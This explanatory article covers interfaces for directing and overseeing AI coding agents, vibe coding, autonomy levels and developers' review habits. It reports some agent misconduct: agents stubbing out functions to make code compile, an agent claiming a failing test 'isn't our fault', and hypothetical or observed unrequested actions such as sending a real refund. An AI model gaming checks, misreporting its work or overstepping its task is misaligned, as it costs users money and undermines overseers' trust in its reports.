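# Interface design for directing AI agents and building software by prompting

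## What directing an agent involves

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it do more than return text, such as run commands, edit files, open web pages or send messages. Directing one means telling it what to do, watching what it does and stepping in when it goes wrong. How much of this a person can manage depends a good deal on the interface, which may be a chat window, a code editor or a page of buttons marked "allow" and "deny".

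The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement to the term's first uses in computer science in the 1970s, and finds that the leading AI companies still stress different things. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Anthropic's definition is more useful for interface design because it makes clear that the user has handed over the choice of steps.

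### The loop, and the person outside it

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the goal and produces a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as running a command or editing a file. The surrounding software carries out the action and adds the result to the record. The model then reads the updated record and produces another tool call. The loop ends when the model returns a final message instead of a tool call, or when somebody stops it.

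Suppose a music teacher who has never programmed types a paragraph asking an agent for a web app where pupils can book lessons, pay for them, and get a refund if they cancel in good time. The agent looks at an empty folder, writes a file that describes pupils and lessons, writes a booking page, and starts the app. When an error shows that a component is missing, the agent installs it and restarts the app. By the time it reports that the app is ready, it may have made several hundred tool calls in response to that one paragraph. Software engineer Simon Willison's *Agentic Engineering Patterns* (2026) defines coding agents by their ability to run the code they write, which lets them test and revise it without turn-by-turn guidance.

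That leaves the teacher with three jobs: to specify, to monitor and to correct.

Specifying software is harder than her paragraph suggests. She doesn't say how long before the lesson counts as "in good time", whether the pupil gets the card fee back, or what happens when the teacher cancels. A written specification, meaning a statement of what the software must do, would settle these points. Without one, the agent will probably fill each gap with something plausible and carry on.

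A teacher directing an agent can monitor its work through the trace, a record of its steps, reasons, actions and results, but much of the trace uses vocabulary she doesn't know. She might miss a silent defect, an error that causes no failed test, crash or warning, such as a refund rule that pays back a whole ten-lesson package when a pupil cancels one lesson. She might also miss overreach, an action beyond what she asked for. For example, an agent she has given access to her payment account could test the refund button by sending a real refund she never asked for.

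Correcting an agent means noticing a fault, stopping the agent if it is still running, and describing the fault well enough for the agent to fix it in the next round. Many products also check actions between tool calls, either with a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or deny one action before it runs, or with automated review, in which a second model does the checking. Oversight is the general name for this work before, during and after the run.

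Users are often unsure which parts of the work they must do themselves. Lassiter and Bent describe a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from the agent. Some also hesitated to type anything because they could not tell how much the agent would do in response, which Shome and colleagues called "prompt gambling".

### Vibe coding

On 2 February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, coined the term "vibe coding" for a way of working that skips most of these jobs. (Accounts often date his post to 6 February, but O'Toole (2025), in *Word*, copied the original timestamp to a linguists' mailing list.) The post, which Willison (2025) reproduces, describes a state in which you "forget that the code even exists". Karpathy spoke his requests aloud to a coding tool. He always pressed "Accept All" and no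 longer read the diffs, the displays that mark which lines a change adds or removes. He pasted error messages back without comment. When a bug would not go away, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it did. He thought this was "not too bad" for "throwaway weekend projects".

Within weeks, people were using "vibe coding" for anything a programmer wrote with AI help, as Willison (2025) complained in March in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*. He used the term for building software with a language model "without reviewing the code it writes". If a person had reviewed the code, tested it thoroughly and could explain it to someone else, he considered it ordinary software development, regardless of the model's part in it. Karpathy replied, in a message that Willison (2025) reposted, that definitions would take time to settle, and that he himself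 rarely went "full out vibe coding" and more often still looked at the code.

The term "vibe coding" did not keep Willison's narrow sense. Collins Dictionary made it the word of the year for 2025 and defined it, as Euronews (2025) reported, as "the use of artificial intelligence prompted by a natural language" to help write computer code. That definition would include a professional who reads every line. BBC's *'Vibe coding' named word of the year by Collins Dictionary* (2025) focused instead on people who have never learned to program and can now get a basic app by describing it.

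*Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 publications, blog posts and reports dated up to September 2026 and gives a minimal and a stricter definition of vibe coding. In the minimal definition, a person states what they want in natural language, a model writes and revises the code, and the person steers with further messages. The stricter definition adds that the person does little or no line-by-line review and accepts or rejects the result mainly by how it behaves. Of the 239 sources that characterised the practice, 69% described it as turning natural language into code, 33% as agentic or semi-autonomous development and 14% as development by non-programmers, with some sources counted in more than one category.

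A study of developers who prompt a model and then inspect its code can't show much about the safety of code that nobody inspects, even if both practices go by the same name. For questions of oversight, the narrow sense of the term is more useful, meaning building software through prompts while reading little or none of the code.

Even the narrow sense has an unclear boundary, and it has become less clear. In *Vibe engineering*, Willison proposed a separate name for the accountable kind of work, and he later settled on "agentic engineering". In May 2026, Willison (2026) admitted in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* that he had stopped reviewing every line that agents wrote for him, even in production software. He compared this to relying on another team's image-resizing service in a large company, whose code he wouldn't read unless something broke. The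 comparison made him uneasy because an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to protect. He also saw a "normalization of deviance", in which each batch of unread code that turns out fine makes it easier to trust the next, until that trust is misplaced.

### Five levels of autonomy

How much an agent leaves to the user also depends on its developers' choices. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They argue that developers can choose it separately from capability. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run unattended all day, while a far more capable one can stop and consult its user before every action. They illustrate this with a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, keeping the request, model, tools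 and computer the same and varying only the user's role.

| Level | User's role | Who plans | Controls the user has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Calls on the agent when needed; approves any action it suggests before it runs |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent | Edits the plan and the agent's output directly; divides up the tasks; can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | Comments, answers questions, requests changes, pauses the agent or has it rerun a step; may have no way to take over |
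| 4 | Approver | The agent | Lists in advance which actions need approval; allows or refuses them; supplies passwords and other missing items |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | Reads activity logs; can press an emergency off-switch |

At level 2, the user is a collaborator who can edit the work directly, for example by opening the shared document and rewriting a paragraph. At level 3, the user is a consultant and has to ask the agent to rewrite it. Before writing the final report, a level-3 agent might ask the user what the report should be like, whereas a level-4 agent has already chosen a format, such as a casual document with bullet points, and asks the user to approve it.

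Feng and colleagues think level 4 suits tasks with many low-stakes decisions, but they leave open how to keep approvers from "meaningless rubber stamping" and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. They are wary of level 5 because small errors can compound over many steps with nobody to catch them, and they think the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for work so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse, and for closed environments such as a sandbox, which limits the files, networks and systems an agent can reach.

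The scheme is a good description of what a design permits but a weaker guide to what happens, because people can decline to use the controls they have. Karpathy had a collaborator's controls and could have rejected any change or edited any file, but he pressed "Accept All". The scheme also gives one level to a whole agent, while the music teacher would probably like different levels for different tasks. She may be content to observe while the agent picks colours for the booking page, but want a veto over anything that involves money. The level-4 list of actions that need approval partly provides this.

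The autonomy test proposed by Feng and colleagues seems to measure an agent's capability as well as its design, though their framework is meant to separate the two. Testers would run the agent on a set of tasks with no user, then add user involvement round by round until it passes. The least involvement it needs to pass would determine its autonomy level. An agent that never consults anyone but fails its tasks would therefore score below level 5.

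### Two older ideas

Telling a machine what to do and watching it work have long been difficult, and much of the thinking about agents borrows from two texts from the 1980s.

Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, describes a mismatch between a person's goals, such as a warm bath, and a machine's controls and states, such as the flow through a hot pipe and a cold one. He divides the mismatch into two gulfs, an image he credits to his colleagues Jim Hollan and Ed Hutchins. The gulf of execution runs from the person's goals to the machine. To cross it, the person must form an intention, work out a sequence of actions and carry it out through the inputs the machine accepts. The gulf of evaluation runs from the machine back to the goals, and crossing it means perceiving the machine's state, interpreting it and comparing it with the goal. Users can cross the gulfs through effort and learning,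 or designers can narrow them. For example, a tap with a single lever lets bathers control the things they care about, with flow set in one direction and temperature in the other.

Norman's own refrigerator had two controls, labelled "freezer" and "fresh food", which affected each other in ways that weren't clear from the labels. According to the instruction plate, he had to allow 24 hours for the temperatures to settle, and by the time he saw a result, he could no longer remember which action had caused it. He suspected that the refrigerator had one thermostat and one cooling unit, with one control for the thermostat and the other for the share of cold air going to each compartment. He thought the task would have been much easier if the plate had explained this. He lacked a conceptual model, an idea of how the refrigerator worked.

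Prompting an agent is like using the single-lever tap in that the teacher names what she cares about and the agent works out the sequence of actions. This removes much of the gulf of execution, though she still has to form the intention. The gulf of evaluation may well get wider, because she has no conceptual model of the code and the feedback can be slower than the refrigerator's. A faulty refund rule, for example, has no visible effect until a pupil cancels, perhaps weeks later.

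Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers of systems such as chemical plants and flight decks automate what they can and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Automation undermines the ability to do either. Manual skill and the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault both decay without use. Yet operators tend to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than average. They also need a feel for the current state of the process. People who ran plants by hand might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to acquire it, but an operator who has just been summoned by an alarm does not have that time.

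People also struggle to monitor automated systems. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments to argue that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And when a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person can't check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

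It is debatable how far this applies to agents. A pilot cannot pause an aircraft in flight, whereas the teacher can stop her agent and think about it overnight, and Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. The argument about taking over therefore probably has less force for an app still under construction than for an agent that is already sending refunds. The argument about watching seems to apply almost in full. Bainbridge also reported that the automated plants of 1983 were thought to be "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Experienced programmers who direct agents today are like those former operators, while the teacher is like the later generation because she has no programming skill to fall back on.

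### Four views

People who build, use and study agents favor different ways of overseeing them. Some would judge software by what it does. They would have the teacher book a lesson, pay, cancel and check that the refund is correct, without having to read the code. Others want a written specification and a plan that the user approves before the work starts, and a person who reviews each change during the work. A third group expects people to tire of permission prompts and stop reading them, so it would confine the agent to a sandbox and let automated review block dangerous actions. A fourth group sees the overseer's attention as the scarce resource, and would design what the interface shows and when it interrupts to fit the limited attention a person can give.

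## The case for judging software by what it does, without reading the code

*Good Vibrations?* (Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2025) quotes a programmer with 46 years' experience on what vibe coding means: "All you care is that it behaves the way that you expect". Karpathy thought this was good enough for throwaway weekend projects. People who hold the strongest form of this view think it is a sound way to build much of the software a person might need, and that it lets people who will never learn to program make their own software.

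### Prompt, preview, complaint

Ong, Livingstone and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe coding for clinicians*, recommend starting with the smallest version that does the essential job. The user describes it in a prompt, runs the result, tries some awkward cases and reports any problems, pasting in an error message if necessary. Once a feature works, the user saves a copy and asks for the next one. Ong and colleagues advise small, specific requests because broad ones are more likely to change something elsewhere that already worked.

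One example comes from an eye clinic, where doctors need to know how long ago each patient had their last injection. Missed and delayed appointments make this tedious to work out on a calendar. A clinician described a page that calculates the gap between two dates in weeks and days, with the second date set to today by default. The page was ready after several rounds, in under fifteen minutes. The clinicians also looked over the code before using it, but anyone with a calendar could have checked the results.

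Browser-based platforms such as Lovable and Replit put this loop in one place. Users can type requests into the chat box at any level of precision. In *Vibe coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) analysed about eight and a half hours of video of programmers thinking aloud while working this way, and found that their prompts mixed loose wishes about style with exact technical instructions. The live preview runs the program, so users can see what a change did and discover what they forgot to ask for. One programmer in the videos was extending a chat app and noticed only while trying it out that it needed a stop button.

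Screenshots help when a fault is hard to put into words. A programmer making an animated diagram struggled to describe where the arrows should go and tried to send a picture instead. The chosen model couldn't use it, though screenshots worked in other videos.

Version history matters most to people who can't repair code by hand, because going back to the last version that worked may be their only way to fix a problem. It therefore has to be easy to find. The programmer with the diagram didn't know how to undo the model's changes and struggled to find a checkpoint in the menus. A Reddit user quoted by Pimenova and colleagues got carried away and ended up with 30 changed files and hours of work missing from the version history. One-click publishing gives the program a web address, so that other people can try it and report problems too.

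Building software by prompting and checking the result can be irritating even for people who can program. Zeng, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Generation of Interactive Visualizations with Vibe Coding*, gave 78 computer science students a week to build an interactive visualization, mostly by prompting. The students thought this sped up the work, and they rated fixing bugs by prompt above fixing them by hand. But 26% said they had to keep switching between the chat and the preview, and 37% complained that a new prompt might improve the result but also introduce new deviations from what they wanted. Zeng and colleagues suggest letting users click on an element in the preview to drag or annotate it, and lock the parts that the agent must leave alone.

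### Why checking can be easier than writing

The main argument for judging software by what it does is that checking it this way is easier than writing it. Writing the refund feature of the lesson-booking app requires knowing a programming language, a payment company's interface and the many ways code can mishandle dates. To check the feature, the music teacher books a £30 lesson for next week, cancels it and sees whether the £30 is refunded. She may not be able to state her refund rule in general terms, but she knows what should happen in each case she cares about, and she can see what the app does. If the two differ, she complains to the agent, and it revises the code, which she couldn't do herself.

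This also narrows Norman's gulf of evaluation, because the teacher can cancel a test booking on the first afternoon instead of waiting for a pupil to cancel a real one.

Defenders can add that reading the code often works poorly in practice. The programmers Sarkar and Drosos watched rarely read line by line. They glanced at the size and shape of the coloured changes and at a few familiar names, and one accepted a large number of changes within two seconds. Pimenova and colleagues quote a developer who ends the day exhausted from being in "constant code review mode", and another whose 400-line program had grown to 3,000 lines that neither the developer nor the model could read. If the real choice is between skimming the code and trying out the program, trying it out is probably a better way to find many faults.

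The argument holds only when the person can see a fault and recognise it as one. A student in the study by Zeng and colleagues made a crime map of New York. When the student narrowed the period from 2006–2024 to 2013–2014, the highest count fell from about 302,000 to about 34,000, but the agent's code rescaled the colours to fit the smaller numbers, so the map looked much the same. Everything was on the screen, but recognising the fault took some knowledge of maps. Security flaws and other hidden defects may never appear on the screen.

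### When a test suite is the judge

Programmers can automate much of their testing with a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the software and compare each result with the expected one. With a thorough enough suite, they might be able to judge code they don't have time to read.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a large-scale attempt in detail. Bun, which Jarred Sumner created, is a tool for running JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. It was written in the language Zig, which leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and Sumner was tired of the crashes and leaks caused by forgetting to do so. Rust, another language, prevents many of these mistakes. In eleven days, up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude at a time translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. Sumner puts the price at around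 $165,000 and thinks the job would have taken three engineers about a year by hand.

The team had written Bun's tests in TypeScript, a different language from either the old version or the new one, so the same tests could check both. On Linux, the suite made 1,386,826 checks in 60,624 tests. Sumner did not skip or delete any tests, made sure they actually ran, and merged the new code only after the suite passed on all six platforms Bun supports.

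But Sumner also read the guide that told the agents how to translate each Zig pattern, went through the agents' output for most of the eleven days, and compared "a lot of the code" with the original side by side. He doesn't say what share of the million added lines he compared. At least two other copies of Claude reviewed every line. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. When Sumner found a recurring fault, he changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code himself. For example, when asked to make everything compile, some agents replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, so he gave the reviewers a rule for rejecting such workarounds.

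Both the tests and the reviewers missed nineteen known regressions, things that used to work and no longer did, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, Rust left a line out of the released version because it counted as a debugging check, but that line also contained a step that Bun's development server needed. The regressions show that even 1.4 million checks leave gaps, but they are weak evidence for more reading, because a person comparing the two versions by eye could easily miss the problem in a line like that.

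Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the outcome. He reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, switched to the Rust version of Bun in June and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in the copy of Claude Code on his own computer, which supports the claim that the new version is widely used.

Willison (2026) classes the project as agentic engineering, and it did involve much more than pressing "Accept All". It also had an advantage that most projects lack, because the old program already defined what the new one should do. Someone who starts from an empty folder has no existing tests, and tests that the agent writes may repeat its misunderstanding of the request.

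### Who works this way, and why

Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who said they vibe code: 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals. The paper defines vibe coding as generating software through prompts, judging it mainly by running it, and prompting again when it fails. This definition can include people who read more than a little of the code, and the typical respondent in every group agreed that they test or review the code carefully before using it. The table shows median scores on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

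| | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibe code for work | 28% | 32% | 69% |
| Vibe code as a hobby or creative activity | 65% | 54% | 35% |
| Can build software they could not have built otherwise | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Usually run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Prompt again instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Sometimes give up on debugging because they can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

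Speed, enjoyment and reduced mental effort appealed to all three groups about equally. Non-developers differed from professionals in valuing software they couldn't have made otherwise, and 46% of them never code in any other way. People at every level commonly ran the program to see whether it worked. About 45% of professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only people who said they never do were non-developers.

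All three groups found the code useful for prototypes but often flawed. Fawzy and colleagues conclude that vibe coding is "partially democratising" because it spreads the ability to make software more widely than the ability to evaluate it. However, they relied only on self-reports, and professionals may be less willing than others to admit to careless habits.

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) follows one project by Cristina Mancas, a primary school teacher in Bucharest. She has no background in software development, though she is a skilled user of programs made with Microsoft Access, a database tool. She wanted an app to track school trips, including which pupils had signed up and which hadn't paid. She wrote most of the description in Romanian, and her co-author Christian Mancas, a database expert, added four technical requirements. Google AI Studio,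 a browser-based tool for building apps by prompting, produced the app in about seven minutes, and publishing it took another three.

The app came with a summary, also in Romanian, stating that it met all the requirements. The two co-authors spent more than 24 hours testing it and found that it did not. Cristina Mancas tested how the app behaved, while her co-author examined the database design, queries and backup file. Much of it worked well. For example, the app rejected duplicate pupils, and when she filled a class, it listed only the children who were old enough and not yet enrolled elsewhere that year.

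But the app limited birth dates only when they were picked from the calendar, and it accepted any date she typed, including one in the future. A pupil's age stayed the same when the birth date changed. In a table of trip totals, the headings were one column too far to the left. The testers could move a trip to the year 1 and enter the same trip twice for the same class on the same day, though the description had not ruled out either. They plan to send their list of bugs and suggestions to Google AI Studio and report on the corrected version later, so the case shows a non-programmer finding bugs but not yet getting them fixed.

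The faults in that list all showed up in use. Reading the underlying query helped explain why the headings had slipped, but anyone could see that they had. The testing was slow, though. Christian Mancas, an expert, built a comparison app in Access in about four hours, and testing the generated app took about six times as long. The two were testing for publication, so an ordinary user would probably stop sooner. Checking was easier than writing only in the sense that the teacher could do most of the checking and could have done none of the writing.

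### Does directing an agent still take a programmer?

Sarkar and Drosos argue that vibe coding moves programming expertise to other tasks and doesn't remove the need for it. The programmers in their videos used their knowledge to give the model the right context, judge its code at a glance and decide when to stop prompting and edit by hand. When one of them got a blank screen, he or she found an error message in the browser's developer console, while the music teacher with the same problem could report only the blank screen. The same programmer also noticed that the app was trying to connect to the wrong database and corrected the settings file.

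Deciding how far to trust the model is another skill. Pimenova and colleagues, who studied 134 posts with their comments and interviewed 11 people, found that some vibe coders give the model narrow tasks, while those who trust it more also let it make design decisions. Many vibe code only for weekend projects and personal tools, and some avoid it when passwords or sensitive data are involved. Making these choices requires some sense of which projects are risky, which a newcomer may not have.

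A defender can reply that the videos show people using programming expertise but can't show whether the work would have failed without it. Sarkar and Drosos had considered comparing programmers with non-programmers, but dropped the idea because everyone in their videos had programming expertise. They also collected the videos in spring 2025, when programmers were still copying error messages from the browser into the chat by hand. An agent that runs its own code can now find many of those errors on its own. Some of the skills also have little to do with programming, and people can learn them through practice, such as asking for one thing at a time or starting a new chat when the old one deteriorates.

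The survey gives mixed support to the point about practice. Fawzy and colleagues found that people who had vibe coded for longer were less inclined to prompt again instead of debugging, but they didn't check the code any more often. People who had spent more hours coding without AI did check it more often. A defender would object that the survey asked how often people check the code, while the proposal is to check what the program does.

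That seems fair, but it doesn't help a person who can see a fault but can't get it fixed. Non-developers were the most likely to give up for that reason. Even among the computer science students studied by Zeng and colleagues, 59% had to change between 10% and 30% of the code by hand. Expertise probably matters more for getting unstuck when repeated prompts don't help than for noticing that something is wrong.

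### A morning as a pupil

On this view, the music teacher should spend a morning pretending to be one of her pupils. She puts the payment system in test mode so that no money moves, then books a lesson, pays, and cancels it a week ahead. She cancels a second lesson an hour before it starts. She cancels one lesson out of a package of ten, which would expose the faulty rule that refunds the whole package, and then cancels a lesson as the teacher. She opens the app in two windows and tries to book the same slot in both. The school-trips app checked only dates picked from the calendar, so she also types some dates.

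She has to decide what should happen before she can judge any of these attempts, so she also settles questions that her first prompt left open, such as whether the card fee is refunded. She can then ask the agent to turn her list into automatic tests and run them after every change. She would then have a very small version of Sumner's suite, with expected results she chose herself. She should still repeat a few of the attempts by hand. One person Pimenova and colleagues interviewed had an agent report that all the tests passed except one that "isn't our fault", although the tests had worked before the agent started.

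Whether a morning is enough depends on what the app does. Ong and colleagues sort the tools that clinicians make into three tiers. A date calculator for the maker's own use needs only the maker's testing. A department's scheduling tool needs a second person to review its logic and a named person to maintain it. A tool that patients use, or that handles identifiable data, needs formal review before anyone relies on it, preferably with a professional developer's help. The tiers are meant for health care, but the same reasoning would let the teacher start using a private lesson calendar that afternoon, while an app that stores children's names and takes their parents' money would need someone else to review it first.

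## The case for planning first and reviewing each change

The music teacher spends a morning testing after the agent has made all its choices. People who favour planning and review want the user to make the important choices first, then read what the agent did with them. The user decides the design, and the agent carries it out in pieces small enough to check.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers. One had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent alone with a project. This developer said that any software problem has thousands of solutions, and that the agent would settle an important technical question one way, forget about it, and settle it differently hours later. Another developer approved every line because colleagues made decisions in meetings that relied on someone knowing exactly how the code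 worked. An agent that wrote perfect code would solve the first developer's problem, but someone would still need to understand the code for those meetings.

### What the user writes down first

The most general control is a text file of instructions that the agent loads at the start of every session. Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md and, if there is none, can read AGENTS.md, which other coding agents also use. Anthropic suggests adding a rule when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when the user repeats a correction from the last session. Rules should be concrete enough to verify, so "Run npm test before committing" is better than "Test your changes". Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines, because Claude follows longer files less reliably.

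Claude treats these files as "context, not enforced configuration". If the teacher writes "never send a real refund", the agent will probably comply, but agents sometimes break stated rules, and the file can't prevent that. To block an action, she needs a hook, a script that the surrounding software runs at a fixed point regardless of the model's output.

Plan mode covers a single task. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude reads files, runs commands to explore, and writes a plan, while the software normally blocks edits to the source code. The user can open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it, or choose "No, keep planning" and say what to change. When approving the plan, the user chooses either to review each edit as it comes or to have Claude Code switch to auto mode, its form of automated review.

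Most new sessions now also start in auto mode, which nudges Claude to keep working rather than stop to ask clarifying questions. A user who approves a plan this way has planned first but has not committed to reviewing anything, so the plan should include any question that matters. The agent described in xAI's *Plan Mode* can enter plan mode on its own when a task looks ambiguous, which may help users who don't notice the ambiguity.

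A written specification takes more work than a plan and remains useful after the task is done. Amazon's coding tool Kiro writes the specification as three documents, and the user confirms each before Kiro writes the next. In the *Requirements-First Workflow*, Kiro turns the user's description into a list of requirements, and the user adds any missing cases. Kiro then generates a design that covers components, data and error handling, and the user judges whether the technical approach makes sense. Finally, Kiro breaks the design into tasks that the user can run one at a time. If the requirements change later, the user edits them and has Kiro update the other two documents.

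Kiro writes requirements in a fixed pattern called EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax: "WHEN [condition/event] THE SYSTEM SHALL [expected behavior]". An example in Kiro's *Feature Specs* requires that when a user submits a form with invalid data, the system shows the errors next to the relevant fields. A sentence like this is easy to turn into a test, and filling in the "when" makes people think of conditions they would otherwise skip. Kiro can also search the requirements for conflicts and gaps before it starts on the design. Its "Quick Spec" option asks its questions at the start and then produces all three documents without waiting for the user's approval.

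GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) introduced Spec Kit, a free toolkit that brings a similar sequence to other companies' agents. The user gives the "what" and "why" first and the technical direction second, and the agent then writes the task list. People who don't know what to put in a specification can ask the agent to interview them. Anthropic's *Best practices* recommends doing this for larger features, then starting a new session from the finished document. Anthropic thinks time spent making a specification precise helps more than time spent watching the agent build it.

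Once the requirements are settled, somebody can write the tests before any code exists. Anthropic suggests having one copy of Claude write the tests and another write code to pass them. Writing the tests first means they have to follow the request rather than the code, whose mistakes they could easily copy. A hook can then run the tests whenever the agent tries to finish and send it back to work if they fail, although Claude Code lets the agent stop after the hook has blocked it eight times in a row. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the code as "a complete black box". That is almost the same approach as the one recommended by people who judge software by its behaviour.

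### Reading the change

Most people who plan first still want to read the code, or at least the diff for each change. One developer in the interviews reviews agents' diffs as they would a colleague's, starting with an overview of the files, then moving to the key areas and finally the small things. According to OpenAI's *Best practices*, a user of the Codex app can click on a row of the diff and write a comment, which the agent receives as context for its next turn. The user then doesn't have to explain in the chat where the problem is.

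Anthropic also suggests adding a second reviewer, a fresh copy of the model like those that checked Sumner's translation of Bun, to compare the diff with the plan and report what is missing. Anthropic warns that a model asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and that fixing them all leads to needless code.

### Stopping, steering and going back

Pressing Escape in Claude Code stops the agent mid-action and keeps the conversation, so the user can redirect it. Many products also accept new instructions during a run, but they differ on when the agent receives them. GitHub's *Steering and queueing*, written for programmers who build on its Copilot agent, describes two kinds of message. Messages are queued by default, which means they wait until the current turn ends. A steering message takes effect within the turn, after any tool call the agent has already committed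 to. Copilot's own command-line tool, however, treats anything the user types during a run as steering. Replit's *Message Queue* lets users choose between the two.

Suppose the teacher sees the agent testing the refund button and types "don't use real money". If the product queues her message, the agent won't read it until the test is over. Even a steering message won't stop a refund that the agent has already requested. She should stop the agent first and explain afterwards.

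Steering an agent mid-run often fails anyway. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that a redirected agent "doesn't get back on track", so the developer stops it, rewrites the prompt and starts again. Anthropic similarly advises users who have failed twice to correct the same fault to clear the conversation, which is by then full of failed attempts, and write a better first prompt. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips* recommends going back to plan mode as soon as something goes wrong.

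Users who can program may also edit the code themselves. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched some developers fix the agent's code by hand. One said this saved "re-explaining everything later". Editing alongside the agent can be awkward, though. Another developer remarked, "well, that's not nice", when the agent made an unrequested change to a file the developer was editing.

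The last resort is to go back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of an earlier state. Claude Code saves one before each prompt, keeps the 100 most recent in a session, and can restore the code, the conversation or both. But Anthropic says checkpoints track only the changes Claude makes with its file-editing tools. Rewinding won't bring back a file the agent deleted with a terminal command, or undo most edits by subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts. Anthropic tells users to also keep a full history in a version control system such as Git.

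Neither kind of history covers anything outside the project's files. If the agent has emailed every pupil, deleted a booking from a live database or sent £30 to a parent's card, the teacher can revert the code that did it, but that won't unsend the emails, restore the booking or return the money. She needs to check actions like these before they run.

### How experienced developers work

The makers' advice explains what the controls are for, but it comes from companies with products to sell. Huang and colleagues, at UC San Diego and Cornell, studied how developers use the controls. Between August and October 2025, they watched 13 developers with three to 25 years of professional experience work for 45 minutes each on a task they chose, then interviewed them. They also surveyed 99 developers with at least three years' experience.

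Eleven of the 13 developers controlled the design by writing the plan themselves, revising the agent's draft, or having the agent polish their own draft. The other two were debugging and had nothing new to design. Two people had plans of more than 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at once. The median developer averaged 1.8 steps per prompt. One developer described a feature for scoring annotations in three detailed steps and ended the prompt by asking for "just step 1".

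Nine of the 13 developers reviewed every change, and all nine were working in their own field. Three others, working in unfamiliar areas, did not necessarily read the code. They closely watched the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour, and two of them refused to let the agent install extra software packages. The last developer used the agent to explain the code and wrote the changes himself.

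The survey helps explain the caution. Among respondents who mentioned each kind of task, 28 thought agents were suitable for following a well-defined plan and two thought they were unsuitable. For producing code that needs no checking or changes, five thought agents were suitable and 23 thought they were unsuitable. For business logic and other work that requires knowledge of the field, two thought they were suitable and 15 thought they were unsuitable. The teacher's refund rule is business logic, and the agent can't know it unless she writes it down. Thirteen respondents favoured letting agents help with high-level plans and 23 opposed it.

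The study's title is slightly stronger than its evidence, since three of the 13 developers did not read all the code, and people may read more carefully while researchers watch. The study also describes how experienced developers worked with 2025 models but doesn't measure whether their way of working improved the software. Huang and colleagues expect supervision to remain necessary but think better agents may reduce the need to read line by line. Willison seems to be an example, since by May 2026 he had stopped reading every line, even of production code.

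### The shortcuts people take

Dhanorkar and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers also worked at Microsoft. The researchers sort the work of oversight into four forms.

| Form of oversight | What developers did | What made it hard |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control (before the task) | Wrote instruction files; listed things the agent must never delete | Several felt they had little control, and some left the defaults alone |
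| Co-planning | Drafted plans with the agent; split up tasks; wrote the crucial piece of code themselves | They couldn't tell in advance how much detail the agent needed |
| Real-time monitoring | Glanced at logs; noticed when a run took unusually long | Most rarely did it, and redirecting the agent was unreliable |
| Post hoc review (afterwards) | Read diffs; ran tests; asked for diagrams of the code | Code they hadn't written was slow to read, and each fix required another review |

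Watching the agents came last, which probably would not have surprised Bainbridge. The developers had less need to watch because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so it is unclear how these developers would cope with an all-day run.

They also admitted to taking shortcuts in their reviews. Some assumed the agent had done what the plan described. One looked only at the plan and the result and said, "I don't care what it does in between." Others treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary to check that it seemed consistent. Some trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One of them, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, shipped a feature written in it after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

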